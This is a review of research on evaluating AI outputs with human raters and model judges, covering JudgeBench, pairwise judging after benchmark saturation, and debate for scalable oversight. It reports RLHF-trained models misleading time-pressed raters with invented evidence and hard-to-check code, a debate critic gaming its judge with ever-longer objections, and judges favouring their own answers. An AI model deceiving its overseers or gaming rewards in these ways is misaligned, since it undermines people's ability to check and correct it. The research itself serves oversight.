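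A difference in taste is easy to correct. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons on the 87 qualities and used labelled pairs to learn new weights for the qualities, which raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. But new weights can't fix a judge's mistakes about which answer is correct.

### Training against raters short of time

Wen and colleagues also studied what happens when training rewards answers that look right. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a stand-in for human approval. One model answered two-choice questions about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs.

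The reward for the questions came from a model trained either on human verdicts for this task or on general Chatbot Arena votes. The reward for the programs came from the two easiest tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training. The 35 raters of the question task could read the passage and had three minutes. The 10 students who rated programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

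| Task and reward | Human error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. When the question-answering model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters misjudged its answers more than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The model supported wrong answers with invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The model trained for programming wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters tried. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they didn't put in less effort.

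Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute how much this shows about ordinary training. They inspected the code and found that the reward model for the questions never received the passage. The model in training usually received only the beginning of it, and 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could learn little except how to make its answers sound correct.

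Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at about 50%. When they again withheld the full passage from both models but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain most of the failure to learn, but not all of the original result.

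The reply covers only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so it does not undermine the evidence that these outputs fooled people. Wen's team told its critics that it had left the information out deliberately, because real raters rarely have time to read everything. That defence is reasonable for answers that nobody can check, but the effect would probably not be the same size in training where the reward can detect mistakes.

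*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in another setting. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses. In a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements than before RLHF.

### Preference and correctness

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a test of judges that doesn't depend on human opinion. They argue that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then consider style. To test the second step, they had GPT-4o answer hard questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, with several attempts at each. They kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs in which both answers have much the same style.

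Tan and colleagues found that many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing. They gave a judge no credit if its verdict changed when the order of the answers changed. Coin tosses would score 25% under this rule, so a score just above 50% shows more skill than it seems to.

*Reliability without Validity* tested the same 21 judges on JudgeBench and on the human preferences in MT-Bench, leaving out ties. A judge's accuracy on one test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the other, though the two tests use different pairs.

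| Judge | Agreement with people (MT-Bench) | Correct answer chosen (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

Llama and Claude Opus 4.6 are less than a point apart in matching human preferences, but Llama made almost eight times as many errors when judging correctness. Noise in the human labels hides part of the difference. By the earlier estimate, even a perfect judge would match only about 89% of individual choices in the MT-Bench study. All 21 judges scored between 79% and 85%, so their scores do little to distinguish good judges from excellent ones.

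The pairs also require different skills. MT-Bench compares answers from six chatbots of varying ability, so a judge can often find the preferred answer from its clarity or completeness without solving the problem. JudgeBench pairs mostly lack those clues, so the judge has to find the mistake. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports the same pattern in rankings of whole models, where the judges' preferences closely tracked people's but correlated only weakly with results on tests with fixed answers.

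### Comparing solutions that are all correct

A benchmark is saturated when several models get nearly everything right, so its scores no longer separate them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a judge could still tell which model was more capable by reading how each one reached the correct answer. Harder questions with known answers showed whether the judge was right, so the test didn't rely on human opinion.

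1. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. Seven or eight older models served as references for eight newer ones.
2. Questions that the three strongest older models all answered correctly formed the easy set. Results on the remaining questions gave each model's capability, on a scale that allows for how hard each question is.
3. One of those three older models served as the judge. It read two correct solutions to an easy question, including any visible reasoning, and picked the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders.
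4. Comparisons among the older models showed how strongly the judge's choices reflected real gaps in capability. The researchers used this to convert the newer models' win rates into predictions.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a win rate into an estimate of capability. The log odds of winning equal *k* times the gap in capability between the two models, where *k* measures how sensitive the judge is to that gap. Suppose *k* is 1.5 and a new model wins 75% of its comparisons with an older model whose capability is 1.0. The log odds are 1.10, so the new model's estimated capability is 1.0 + 1.10 / 1.5 = 1.73. The full method averages such estimates over benchmarks and reference models.

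The table shows the average squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline's only information is that every model solved the easy questions, so it estimates each new model's capability as the average of the older models' capabilities.

| Method | All | Science | Maths | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Scoring one solution at a time | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
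| Text features, such as length | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced error by a factor of 5.3 compared with the baseline. In the study's main test, which also penalises unstable predictions, it was the only method that clearly beat the baseline overall. In individual subjects, its advantage was statistically clear only for coding and cybersecurity.

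The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. A harder test is whether judging separates the new models from each other. By the paper's estimates across all questions, the capabilities of the eight coding models from late 2025 had a standard deviation of 0.79. Pairwise judging had a typical error of about 0.41, so it did separate them. The eight from early 2026 were much closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.33, about the same as the typical error for that period. Judging showed that this later group had improved but probably revealed little about how its models ranked.

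The judges relied heavily on the models' reasoning. Hiding it raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. This is a problem when judging leading commercial models, whose reasoning is usually private. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline on all six commercial models tested on coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, when the reasoning was hidden for every model.

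Results from earlier periods were less encouraging. The maths and science tests each covered five half-years, and pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten comparisons. It failed in science in late 2024 and in maths in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026.

The worst errors came when judges from late 2024 assessed maths solutions by the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The average squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others. The judges placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, which is more than the whole spread among the previous half-year's models. Hiding the extra reasoning lowered the error to 3.37, but with so few models the reduction could be due to chance.

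Adding more questions didn't reliably improve predictions and sometimes made them worse, because the judge repeated the same kind of mistake. One physics example suggests how this can happen. Both models gave the right answer, but the newer one included a longer derivation with a false statement in it. The judge preferred the newer model whichever answer came first, and it praised the derivation's rigour but missed the false statement. It had identified the more capable model without checking the work. A team that needs to know whether a particular answer is right can't rely on a judge's ability to pick the more capable model.

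### More time, better tools and experts

People were able to answer the questions in Wen and colleagues' study, since the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. People can therefore serve as a reference again if they have more time and several of them vote, but labelling every pair this way would take too much work.

Tools help only if raters use them to look where the errors are. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run any test they liked, but they mostly wrote simple ones, and training had favoured programs that pass simple tests. Raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could use search engines and leading language models, and the models often supplied a verdict on whether a response was correct. This made the work much faster, but it also lets the model's mistakes into the human labels. If a similar model later serves as the judge, it will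 seem more accurate than it is. A team should have people label some pairs without a model's help, so that it can measure how much that help changes the labels.

Experts are most useful when an answer depends on specialist facts. Expertise doesn't settle questions of taste, and MultiPref's experts often disagreed with each other on these. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant experience and still made many mistakes, though the study didn't compare them with more or less skilled people.

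### Two models arguing before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides which is right. Each model is supposed to expose mistakes that the judge would have missed. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate.

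Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that early results for debate were mixed. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges and found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when there was no such hidden information.

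Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

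The study supports debate less strongly than its 16-point gain suggests. Judges who start below 50% would improve even if the debate confused them into guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give the final accuracy of 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The final accuracies under debate and consultancy differ by 9 points, only about 1.2 standard errors. The study does show that debate can move people away from false beliefs. A weighted vote across several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

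Model judges gained less from debate. In one test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from the debate and more chances to be misled by it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to supply rewards during training. A model solved mathematics problems and, in a second role, criticised the solutions. A weaker judge, which didn't know the answers, then decided whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest.

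Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% with rewards based on the known answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a team without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Some of that stability may have come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch.

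Debate also gave the model a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left less room for sound objections. With an even weaker judge, exploitation started sooner, but an extra round of argument offset this.

Two models can also work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this approach beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate with two stronger judges. The best format seems to depend on the judge, so a team should test the formats with the judge it plans to use.

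### Whether judges can keep pace

Model judges have improved quickly, which is the best argument for optimism. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, chose the correct answer on 66.7% of JudgeBench pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, chose it on 96.4%. In the saturated-benchmark study, pairwise judging didn't become less accurate as new models moved further beyond the strongest older one. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it. For example, a judge that could not have written a program may still find an input that makes it fail.

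But GPT-4o wrote the JudgeBench answers, so today's judges are checking the work of a much weaker model. Tan and colleagues built the test on the idea that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If so, judges will improve on old questions but still fail on those the newest models can't answer consistently. The limit described earlier on how many human labels a judge can save is also tightest when the judge is no better than the system it assesses.

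Other judges won't catch some of the remaining errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check 1,200 answers to medical questions about images, half of them wrong. The models were more likely to accept their own answers than other models' answers, especially when the answers were wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised judge called Jev made 84 confident errors. The median verdict of three language models matched Jev's wrong answer all 84 times, even when the models reasoned at greater length.

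Debate may also fail to make up for an overseer being weaker than the system it judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that modeled four kinds of oversight as games between a stronger system and a weaker overseer. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength, but every method became less successful as the stronger system improved.

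A team can test whether its judge is keeping up with newer models by repeating Tan and colleagues' procedure with a current model. The team needs questions with checkable answers that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and it should build new pairs of right and wrong answers whenever a new model arrives. If the judge's accuracy falls with each new set, it is not keeping up. This is only indirect evidence about work with no checkable answer, because a judge that can find a mistake in a proof may still miss one in a business plan.
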